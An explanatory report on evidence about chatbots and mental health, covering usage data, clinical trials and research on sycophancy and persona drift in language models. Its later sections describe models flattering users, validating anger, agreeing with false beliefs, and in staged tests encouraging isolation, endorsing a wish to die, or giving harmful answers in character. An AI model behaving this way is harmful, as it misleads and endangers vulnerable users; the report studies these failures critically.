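The first two rows count signs of distress in what users wrote, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. They include people who were already ill or suicidal when they opened the app, so they do not show how much of the distress, if any, ChatGPT caused. The third row covers attachment to ChatGPT, which could not exist without ChatGPT but is not always harmful.

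### Companion chats that people read

Records from Claude and ChatGPT may not reflect what happens on companion apps. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 chat histories that 110 adult users of Character.ai and Replika had donated to researchers, excluding histories that consisted only of storytelling. Three to five people coded each history message by message for 14 signs of emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive or reduces a person's autonomy, and for 35 kinds of harm connected to the relationship. At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and at least one harm in 10.5%.

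The first figure includes mild signs of overreliance. In 58 of the 72 histories with any sign, the user had treated the chatbot as a genuine companion, which could mean no more than asking a character about its "life as a spy". In 16 histories, or 14% of the total, users turned to the chatbot itself for comfort, which the researchers coded as emotional dependence. Many of the harms were moments of upset, such as when a man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him and it asked for his name. Nguyen and colleagues report that signs of overreliance often occurred together with harm, but part of that overlap follows from their definitions, because they also counted dependency as a harm.

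The histories provide little evidence about long-term use. Of the 63 users whose files had usable dates, half had histories covering about two and a half hours or less. Donors could also withhold conversations that embarrassed them.

Language models could recognise 12 of the 14 signs well enough to meet the researchers' standard, which suggests that companies could look for them automatically. However, one in five test messages contained the sign being tested for. Most of the signs are far rarer in real use, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

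### From conversations to people

A rate per conversation does not tell us how many people are affected. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 has some serious problem, and that a person has 300 conversations in a year. The chance that a single conversation is free of the problem is 0.999. If the conversations were independent of one another, the chance that all 300 are free of it would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 0.74. The chance of at least one problem would be:

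1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26, or 26%

On that assumption, an event that seems negligible in any one conversation would reach a quarter of regular users within a year.

The assumption that problems fall at random across users is almost certainly wrong, because they cluster in particular people. Someone who believes that the neighbours are spying on him will probably raise it again tomorrow, while someone who uses Claude for spreadsheets may never have such a conversation. If 1,000 people have 300 conversations each, and one conversation in 1,000 is a problem, there are 300 problems. If these fall at random, about 260 people have at least one. If ten people have 30 each, only 1% of users are affected, although the rate per conversation is the same. Those ten people are also much worse off than someone who has one bad conversation in a year.

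The available evidence suggests that emotional use of chatbots is heavily concentrated in a small share of users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. They examined about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode in detail. For the majority of these users, most signs appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations or not at all. In the top tenth of users the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people in more than half of conversations. Over the study period, most users' rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives caused the increase.

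All 6,000 people were among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day, so the study cannot show how common such people are among ordinary users. Voice users may also differ from others. In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar concentration in companion apps, where five of the 114 histories contained 61% of all messages with signs of overreliance. OpenAI's estimates also fit this pattern. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages. Assume, for illustration, that each user sent 20 messages a week. If the signs were spread randomly across messages, about 0.2% of users would show one. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users did, which would mean about three such messages for each of them.

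These records don't show what share of Claude users have had a seriously distorting conversation. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation in isolation, and in the sample for Anthropic's 2025 study, users averaged no more than 1.15 conversations each for any type of emotional conversation. When researchers see each person about once, they can't tell whether 30 troubled conversations came from one person or from 30 people. They would have to follow the same accounts for months and count how many had at least one such conversation and how many had dozens.

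Phang and colleagues linked conversations to user accounts without reading the conversations, so such a count is possible. But only the companies can do it, because they hold the data. They also decide what to publish, and outsiders cannot check the results against the conversations. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so another company could apply the same scales to its own chatbot.

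Even a complete count would not show what happened to people afterwards. If a user writes that she cannot go on, a classifier may record severe vulnerability, but the record looks much the same whether she then phones her sister, goes to sleep or harms herself. Researchers would have to contact her later to find out.

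## Clinical trials: do chatbots reduce symptoms?

Clinical trials can measure changes that conversation records leave out, because researchers question the same people before and after they use a chatbot. In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants at random to the chatbot or a comparison group. With enough participants, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so a difference between them at the end is probably due to the chatbot.

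Most of these trials use two short questionnaires. The PHQ-9 asks about nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks and gives a score from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 asks about anxiety over the same period and gives a score from 0 to 21. Higher scores mean worse symptoms. Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, puts the smallest PHQ-9 difference that matters to patients at about 3.3 points.

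### The Therabot trial

In March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published the first trial of a therapy chatbot built on a language model, in the journal NEJM AI. They had trained the chatbot, Therabot, on invented therapist-patient conversations that their own experts wrote. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the trial included 210 adults who reported clinically significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. The researchers gave 106 of them access to Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts to use it during the first four. The other 104 formed a waitlist control group and got the chatbot after eight weeks.

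After four weeks, average PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waitlist group. The 3.5-point difference is just above the threshold that Kuta gives. At eight weeks, the trial's lead author, Michael Heinz, and his colleagues reported falls of 7.93 and 4.22 points, a difference of 3.7. Therabot users also improved more on anxiety and eating concerns at both times. Effect sizes across the three conditions were medium to large, ranging from 0.63 to 0.90.

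*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* is a summary from Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, where members of the team work. It reports that about 95% of those offered the chatbot, Therabot, tried it. On average, they sent 260 messages, used it on 24 days and spent just over six hours with it. They rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7 and its similarity to a real therapist at 4.9. Dartmouth College funded the work.

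Clinicians supervised all of Therabot's responses, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of how such studies handle risk. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot 13 times for inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore cannot show how Therabot would have performed without supervision.

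In a letter to MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network objected that Therabot's developer had run the study. This is a reason to repeat the study independently, but it does not by itself make the result wrong. The waitlist control matters more for interpreting the numbers.

### Why a 51% fall is not a 51% effect

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* announced that Therabot users with depression had a 51% average reduction in symptoms. The university still quoted the figure in July 2026, in *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*. The figure is the change in users' symptoms from the start of the trial, without a comparison to the waitlist group.

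A hypothetical example shows why the omission matters. Suppose both groups start with an average PHQ-9 score of 16 and the chatbot group falls to 8. The chatbot group's symptoms have halved, regardless of how the waitlist group's scores change.

| Chatbot group | Waitlist group | Fall in the chatbot group | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 8 | 16 to 15 | 50% | 7 points |
| 16 to 8 | 16 to 12 | 50% | 4 points |
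| 16 to 8 | 16 to 8 | 50% | None |

In the last row, people would have improved just as much without the chatbot, yet a press release could still report a 50% reduction in symptoms. In the real trial, the waitlist group's symptoms fell 43% as much as the Therabot group's by four weeks and 53% as much by eight. About half of the advertised improvement would therefore probably have happened without the chatbot.

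Many people in a trial would improve without the chatbot, as would many who turn to one on a bad day. Some find other help, or a problem at work goes away. Comparing chatbot users with people on a waitlist accounts for this improvement, but it can make the chatbot look more effective than it is. People who have been promised help in two months may put off looking for it elsewhere. Chatbot users also rate their own symptoms, knowing that they have the chatbot and expecting it to work.

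*Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety disorder, shows how much the measured benefit can depend on whether users are compared with their own starting scores or with a waitlist. Users of one therapy improved substantially on general anxiety over the course of treatment (d = 0.71), but their advantage over the waitlist was only 0.12, too small to distinguish from chance. General anxiety was not the trial's main outcome, though the two comparisons can differ for any outcome.

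The same caution applies to Ash, a therapy chatbot from Slingshot AI. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, followed Ash users for ten weeks and reported a large fall in depression scores after six weeks (d = 0.80). The study had no control group, so 0.80, like the 0.71 above, measures change within one group. The team, which included Slingshot AI employees, reviewed 1,808 user records and analysed 305 (17%). Some of the others had symptoms that were too mild or needed more intensive care, but the analysis also required at least one follow-up questionnaire, so the results leave out people who quit immediately. The researchers' statistical grouping classed 147 of the 305 as non-responders. The study describes people who kept using Ash, but it doesn't support the claim in its title that the AI reduces depression.

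### Comparing a chatbot with something other than a waitlist

Kuta's trial is especially relevant because it included ChatGPT, and few people in the surveys above chose a therapy chatbot. It assigned 147 English-speaking adults, none of them in psychiatric treatment, to one of three groups for three weeks. One group was to have nine structured sessions with ChatMind, a therapy chatbot that helps users set goals and find small steps towards them. Another was to use ChatGPT as a therapy chatbot in nine conversations of at least ten minutes each. The control group only filled in the questionnaires.

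PHQ-9 scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind (d = 0.47) and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44) than in the control group. Both differences are below the 3.3-point threshold. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire, which also measured how much symptoms interfered with daily life. The ChatGPT result is statistically weaker because the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance and did not correct for testing several outcomes.

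ChatMind and ChatGPT did about equally well, but the trial was too small to show that they are equivalent. Either chatbot could plausibly have up to a nearly medium-sized advantage in reducing depression. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. More than a third of all participants did not fill in the final questionnaire, and people who liked AI at the outset were more likely to fill it in. Some participants came from a well-being app with the same parent company as ChatMind. The ChatGPT group mostly used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT.

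A trial of Limbic Care, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, used a more demanding comparison. The app's developers assigned 540 American adults with raised symptoms of anxiety or depression to either the app or a PDF workbook containing the same exercises. For six weeks, they encouraged both groups to use their material four times a week, but did not pay them to use it. The app group spent an average of 61 minutes using the app, and the workbook group spent an average of 16 minutes using the workbook. About 83% of each group completed the final survey, a much higher share than in Kuta's trial.

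The extra time made no difference to average symptoms. PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.97 points with the app and 2.81 with the workbook, and anxiety declined at the same rate in both groups. The trial had no untreated group, so it cannot show whether either one worked better than no treatment.

The developers emphasise the more favourable finding that people who completed more of the app's personalised "guided sessions" had larger falls in anxiety. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to complete these sessions. Fewer than a third of app users finished even one, and people who were already recovering may have had more energy for them. When the researchers compared app users who had finished at least one session with the more active workbook readers, anxiety and depression fell at similar rates, although daily functioning improved more in the app users.

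The longest comparison lasted a year. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, describes a trial of 400 women and adolescents from racial and ethnic minority groups in the United States who were pregnant or had a young baby. Half received a chatbot for questions about maternal health, and half received a monthly children's book. At the end, depression scores were 0.23 points lower in the chatbot group (plausible range 1.05 points lower to 0.59 points higher), and anxiety scores were almost identical. Participants who used the chatbot more had higher anxiety, but they may have used it more because they were worried.

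The trial tested a chatbot about pregnancy and babies, not therapy, and such a chatbot may do little for someone who is depressed. The women also did not need to be depressed to join, so many may have had little room to improve. Still, the trial shows that a company cannot assume a useful chatbot improves mental health just because people have it for a year.

| Chatbot | Comparison | Time | Extra fall in PHQ-9 score |
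|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waitlist | 4 weeks | 3.5 points |
| ChatMind | Questionnaires only | 3 weeks | 2.7 points |
| ChatGPT | Questionnaires only | 3 weeks | 2.5 points |
| Limbic Care | Workbook with the same exercises | 6 weeks | 0.2 points |
| Maternal health chatbot | Monthly children's books | 12 months | 0.2 points |

The benefit nearly disappears when the comparison group receives something rather than nothing. Five comparisons with different people and products are not enough to prove that the choice of comparison group explains this, and children's books, used as a comparison, are not a treatment for depression. But the Limbic Care result in particular suggests that much of the benefit may come from doing the exercises, whether a chatbot or a document provides them.

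### What the pooled trials show

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, Yesil (2026) reports on a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Depression fell slightly more with a chatbot than in the comparison groups, with an effect size of 0.21. If scores varied as much as in Kuta's trial, that would be about 1.2 points on the PHQ-9. A stricter calculation could not rule out an effect of zero. The effect on anxiety, 0.14, was not statistically significant.

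The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. Few followed participants for more than three months. The headline on Yesil's article is fair to say "fails to prove", but the trials don't show that chatbots are useless either. An effect of 0.21 from mostly weak trials could reflect a modest real benefit or almost none.

Other reviews have found larger effects on depression, but they often mix older chatbots with language models. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found an effect of 0.40 on depression and almost none on anxiety across ten trials. Eight of the ten chatbots chose from prepared replies, as Woebot did, and two generated their own. The researchers repeated their search in August 2026 and found no further trials that met their criteria. *Therapeutic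 Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, a review of 11 trials, reports a larger average effect of 0.46, but results varied so much between trials that the plausible range for the average includes no effect.

The pooled results also depend on the comparison group. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, found an effect of 0.41 on depression when comparison groups received little or nothing. Chatbots had no reliable advantage over other conversational programs, but that result comes from only two small comparisons, and the range of plausible effects was very wide.

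There is even less evidence on how long benefits last. *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support* cites a meta-analysis of 32 trials with 6,089 participants, in which several symptoms improved in the short term but the gains did not consistently last until later follow-ups. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, an overview of earlier reviews, describes a set of 18 trials with interventions lasting two to 16 weeks. Two of these trials followed participants for three months. Of the studies described here, only the maternal health trial lasted six months.

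### What the 16% figure counts

Hua and colleagues (2025) reviewed 160 studies of mental health chatbots published from 2020 to 2024. They sorted the studies by stage, from technical tests of the software, through pilot studies of whether people would use it, to tests of whether symptoms improved. Of the studies that involved language models, 16% had reached the last stage. Articles about AI therapy often cite this figure when they claim that only 16% of language-model chatbots have gone through rigorous clinical testing. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) found the claim in the opening of an April 2026 preprint by Suhas BN and colleagues, which described the figure as a share of chatbot "interventions".

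The 16% is therefore a share of published studies, not of products. It leaves out chatbots on sale that nobody has studied and can count a well-studied one several times. It also does not mean that 16% of studies found a benefit, because a trial that found none would still count as testing efficacy.

The figure is also old. It predates the Therabot trial, and the meta-analysis that Yesil describes found 20 trials of generative AI. There are now a fair number of trials of language-model chatbots, but few are good.

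### The working alliance in trials

Therabot users rated their working alliance with the chatbot at an average of 3.59 on a questionnaire with 12 items, each scored from 1 to 5. The researchers considered this similar to scores in outpatient psychotherapy. Hull and colleagues used the same questionnaire for Ash, with items such as "I believe Ash understands what I am trying to accomplish," and also reported scores comparable to those in traditional care.

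These alliance scores have no comparison group, since people on a waitlist have no therapist to rate. Researchers have to compare them with scores from earlier studies of other people, who may have had more serious problems and different expectations. A chatbot that agreed with everything might also score well on questions about shared goals. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of trials, found that most studies asked about satisfaction or ease of use instead of measuring the alliance directly.

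Comparing two chatbots is more informative. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial in which 160 adults used either the ordinary, scripted Woebot or a version with generative AI, without knowing which they had. The rest of the product was the same, so any difference could be attributed to the generative AI. The trial lasted two weeks, too short to show how an alliance develops over months. According to Yesil, the 20-trial meta-analysis found that generative chatbots engaged users more and seemed more empathetic than scripted ones, but had no advantage in alliance over other conversational programs.

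Hull and colleagues found that a stronger alliance with Ash predicted greater improvement. As with human therapists, the alliance may not have caused the improvement. Testing this would require a trial that varies how warm or agreeable the chatbot is and then measures symptoms.

### Help for people who have none

Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, argues that there are far too few therapists. He says the United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider. Kuta cites estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get minimally adequate treatment, and 8% in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Almost three-quarters of the people who received Therabot were not in any other treatment.

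For someone in that position, a waitlist is a realistic comparison. An improvement of one or two points on the PHQ-9 is small for one person, but it could be worth having if the chatbot costs almost nothing and reaches millions of people. A chatbot is also available in the middle of the night, when people tended to use Therabot more.

The argument depends on what else could be offered as cheaply. A PDF workbook costs less than a chatbot, and in the Limbic Care trial it worked as well on average. The app held people's attention better, which may matter for someone who would never open the workbook. But both groups were paid to fill in weekly surveys, which may have kept them thinking about their mental health more than ordinary users would.

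The people who would use cheap chatbot help often differ from the people in the trials, which also weakens the case for it. The Limbic Care trial excluded anyone who said they were at risk of harming themselves, and the Ash study excluded people with psychotic disorders or active suicidal thoughts. These precautions are reasonable in research, but ChatGPT has no such screening. In Ueda's survey, people with suicidal thoughts were more likely than others to be heavy users of AI for support.

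Therabot's developers do not claim that their result applies to other products, so companies that cite it as evidence for a different chatbot are claiming more than the developers do. Jacobson told the student newspaper The Dartmouth, in *Q&A with Professor Nicholas Jacobson* (2025), that the result was "very specific to the system that we designed". He also planned a trial comparing Therabot with human therapists, partly to seek clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

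### From four supervised weeks to a year alone

We can't assume that the benefit seen in a four-week trial would keep growing at the same rate for a year. People may learn most of what a chatbot can teach them in the first month, or find it less helpful once the advice becomes familiar. In the Limbic Care trial, average use fell from 21 minutes in the first week to five minutes in the sixth. People who still talk to a chatbot after a year are an unusual minority, so we can learn little about them from the average result for everyone who started.

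The Therabot trial could not have shown the chatbot's long-term effects even if the researchers had kept measuring, because the waitlist group received the chatbot after eight weeks and no untreated group remained. Treating the waitlist group is fair to people who need help, but it means that waitlist trials can rarely show long-term effects. The symptom questionnaires would also miss some effects of long use, such as growing loneliness or emotional dependence, which other experiments have measured.

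Staff supervision also makes it harder to apply the results to ordinary use. About 101 people sent Therabot roughly 26,000 messages, and staff corrected 13 replies, or about one for every 2,000 messages. At that rate, someone who used it unsupervised and sent 260 messages a month, or more than 3,000 a year, would get one or two replies that staff would have corrected. The rate for another chatbot could be much higher or lower, and most bad replies do no lasting damage. Still, Heinz concluded from the trial that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

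Some trials comparing AI with human help had similar protections. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), psychologists reviewed the AI's feedback. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, researchers switched the chatbot on only for scheduled sessions, so participants could not talk to it late into the night.

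*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that most other trials of generative chatbots had no human monitoring. These trials are closer to ordinary use, but a harmful conversation could easily go unnoticed. The review of cognitive behavioural chatbots found no serious harm that researchers attributed to a chatbot, but many of the studies did not report adverse events.

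Trials of this size could miss rare harms even with careful reporting. The Limbic Care trial checked for adverse events every week and found no serious ones related to the app among its 322 app users. But if the true risk over six weeks were 0.9%, the chance of seeing none would still be about 5% (0.991^322), so the trial can't rule out a risk slightly below that. Among a million similar users, a 0.9% risk would mean about 9,000 people with serious adverse events related to the app.

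A larger and longer trial would narrow that range, but it could never fully reproduce unsupervised use, because researchers have a duty to act if they learn that a participant is suicidal.

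## Why chatbots agree too much and why their character shifts

Experiments on the models put no patients at risk, and researchers can run them thousands of times, changing one thing at a time. These experiments help explain why chatbots flatter people and why the same chatbot can seem like a different character a week or even an hour later.

### How ratings can turn into flattery

A language model that has only learned to predict text may continue a cruel or false passage as readily as a helpful one. Companies therefore train it further, often on people's preferences. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a person chooses the better one. From many such choices, a preference model learns to give every reply a score, r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply people will choose:

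P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), gives the probability that people choose reply A over reply B, where x is A's score minus B's. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. The company then tunes the chatbot to write replies with higher scores.

Suppose a woman writes that her friends have stopped inviting her out and must all hate her. Reply A comforts her and agrees that they have treated her badly. Reply B is also kind, but asks whether there could be another reason. If raters choose A 60% of the time, the preference model learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

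Tuning does not reproduce that 60–40 split. A chatbot tuned only to raise r would write A every time, because A has the higher score. Companies usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the original odds of writing A instead of B by e^(0.41/β). The table assumes the original model was equally likely to write either reply.

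| Penalty strength (β) | Odds of the comforting reply | Share of comforting replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

When the penalty is weak, the chatbot almost always gives the reply that raters slightly prefer. The woman would hardly ever get the other reply, even though raters preferred it four times in ten.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the general condition for the kind of training just described, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Agreement increases if, among the replies the original model would write, those that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than those that don't. In the paper's computational experiments, such gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores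 of agreeing replies that is just large enough to stop agreement from increasing, which would be 0.41 in the example above. But the woman's friends may really have treated her badly, in which case the comforting reply is right and the penalty makes the chatbot worse.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that raters often prefer sycophantic replies to correct ones, and argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. That goes too far, because the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested showed little preference for replies that took over the user's judgement. How strongly training rewards agreement depends on what the company asks raters to look for and what else it rewards.

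### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described a failure of this kind in one of its own models. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For an update to GPT-4o, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

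The new version did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI still completed the release on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

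The user trial could not have caught the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up ratings that probably helped cause it. People may well press the thumbs-up after being told their anger is justified. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused "too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time.

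OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without each change to isolate its effect. The episode therefore makes it plausible that user ratings can tip a model into flattery, but it does not show how much they contributed. Complaints continued after OpenAI restored the old version. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, collected Reddit posts from the second half of 2025. In one post, a user described asking ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT endorsed every suspicion, and the user later concluded that most of the conflict had been imaginary.

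### Training a model to be warm

Training a chatbot to be friendlier can also make it sycophantic, even without user ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of training only for friendliness in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations, with instructions to make the style warmer but keep the content the same. Then they trained five models on the rewritten replies, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o.

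The researchers asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers about medicine, general knowledge, common myths and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

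The gap grew when users seemed vulnerable or mistaken. It reached 11.9 points when users said they were sad and 11 points when they suggested a wrong answer. It shrank to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the chatbot. In the paper's example, a user says they have been feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

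Any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. A company that ran only standard tests would have missed the problem, because the warm models scored about the same as the originals on knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, and refused harmful requests about as often.

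The researchers compared only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals. If GPT-4o softened some facts while adding warmth, the models may have learned the inaccuracy directly from the text. The test questions also have clear answers, unlike most questions about a marriage or a job. The researchers found early signs that the warm models also affirmed users too much when giving personal advice, but the evidence for this is thinner.

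The researchers suggest two explanations. In human writing, warmth often goes with softened truths, so a model that learns one may pick up the other. The people who rate answers during training may also reward warmth over correctness. The extra training in this experiment used no ratings, so the link in human writing may be enough to cause the effect. However, companies had already trained the original models to please people. If the link in human writing is the cause, training on examples of warm disagreement, such as a good therapist's replies, might help. The researchers say that whether a model can learn to be both warm and accurate is still an open question.

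### Finding the default persona inside a model

Sycophancy can be present from the first message, while persona drift develops as a conversation goes on. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for persona drift inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model computes a reply, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers expected a model to produce similar activations when it played similar characters.

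The researchers instructed each model to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and asked every character the same 240 questions. A model judge removed replies that did not fit the character. The researchers then averaged the activations for each character's remaining replies, representing the character as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They also plotted each model's ordinary persona, the helpful assistant.

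The researchers then found the direction along which the points differed most. In all three models, fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and sober ones such as evaluators and consultants were at the other. The ordinary assistant was close to the sober end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activations minus those of the characters. A new reply's position on this axis shows how close the model is to its default persona.

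The researchers tested whether the axis affects behaviour by changing the activations directly. When they pushed Qwen away from the assistant end and told it to act as an economist, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. Pushing models towards the assistant end led to fewer harmful answers to prompts that cast them as dangerous characters.

### Conversations that move a model away from its default

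Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, running 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models being tested stayed close to the default persona when the simulated users asked for help with coding or writing, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The results were similar whichever of three language models played the user.

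Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability tended to move the models away from their default character. For example, one simulated user described a pottery class where their hands had shaken badly. Demands that the model describe its own inner experience had a similar effect. Practical questions and requests for a checklist kept the models near the default.

The model's position on the axis seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. These results only partly fit the word "drift", which suggests a slow slide that builds on itself. Starting a new conversation may help less than expected if the person opens it with the same distress, while a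 practical question might bring the model back without a restart.

Moving away from the default can be harmless, since a good reply to a grieving person should probably sound different from a consultant's report. To test for harm, the researchers had models adopt various characters and then asked them dangerous questions, such as how to run a ransomware attack. Models gave harmful answers more often the further they were from the assistant end of the axis. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The choice of character also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel although both were about equally far from the assistant.

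The evidence of harm in emotional conversations comes from a few staged cases. In one, Qwen told an increasingly isolated user, "I will be with you forever", and supported the user's plan to cut off contact with other people. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind and did not recognise an emergency. Both models moved away from their default character during the conversation. The researchers designed these conversations to bring out worrying behaviour, so the cases show that such failures can happen but not how often.

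### Limiting how far the persona can move

The researchers also tried to hold the models in place with a method they call activation capping. They chose a minimum value, τ, for a reply's position on the axis. At each step, software measures how far the activations, h, extend along the axis, v, and corrects them if they fall short:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. With τ at 10, a position of 12 gives a minimum of 0, so nothing changes. A position of 7 gives a minimum of −3, so the software adds 3 units in the assistant's direction. The researchers set τ near the typical value for the default persona and applied the cap to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

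Capping reduced harmful replies to the dangerous-character prompts by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers tried many settings and chose the best one using these same measures, so the results may somewhat overstate how well capping works. When they replayed the staged conversations with the cap on, the models still offered support but encouraged the users to contact other people. But the users' messages stayed the same in the replay, and a real person might have argued with the more cautious replies or left.

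More than 40% of the harmful replies remained. The tests did not measure whether people would find a capped model cold after a month of conversations. Applying the method requires access to a model's internals, which only the developers of ChatGPT and Claude have for those models. Lu and colleagues did not test any of the leading commercial models.

### Other reasons long conversations go wrong

A persona that a developer sets with written instructions can fade for another reason. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which copies of an older Llama model talked to each other and departed significantly from their assigned personas within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues suspected that the model gave its instructions less weight as the transcript grew. A 300-word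 instruction makes up half of a 600-word transcript but only 1% of a 30,000-word one. However, a model does not weight text simply by length, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

The problem persists in newer models. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations on long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them. Neither the model's maker nor its ability to reason at length predicted how much it would drift. Lu and colleagues had found that models remained stable in coding conversations, but those conversations lasted no more than 15 turns. Compressing old messages into a summary, as many applications do when a conversation becomes too long, did not reliably restore the original persona. The models were continuing transcripts that another model had produced, so the study cannot show how far each would drift in a conversation of its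 own.

More capable models may even be easier to influence. AIhub's *The malleable mind context accumulation drives LLMs belief drift* (2026) reports that models' stated political views shifted toward whatever they had been reading, and that more capable models often shifted further. A chatbot's view of a family might shift in the same way if a user spends months describing a feud from one side, though the experiment did not test that.

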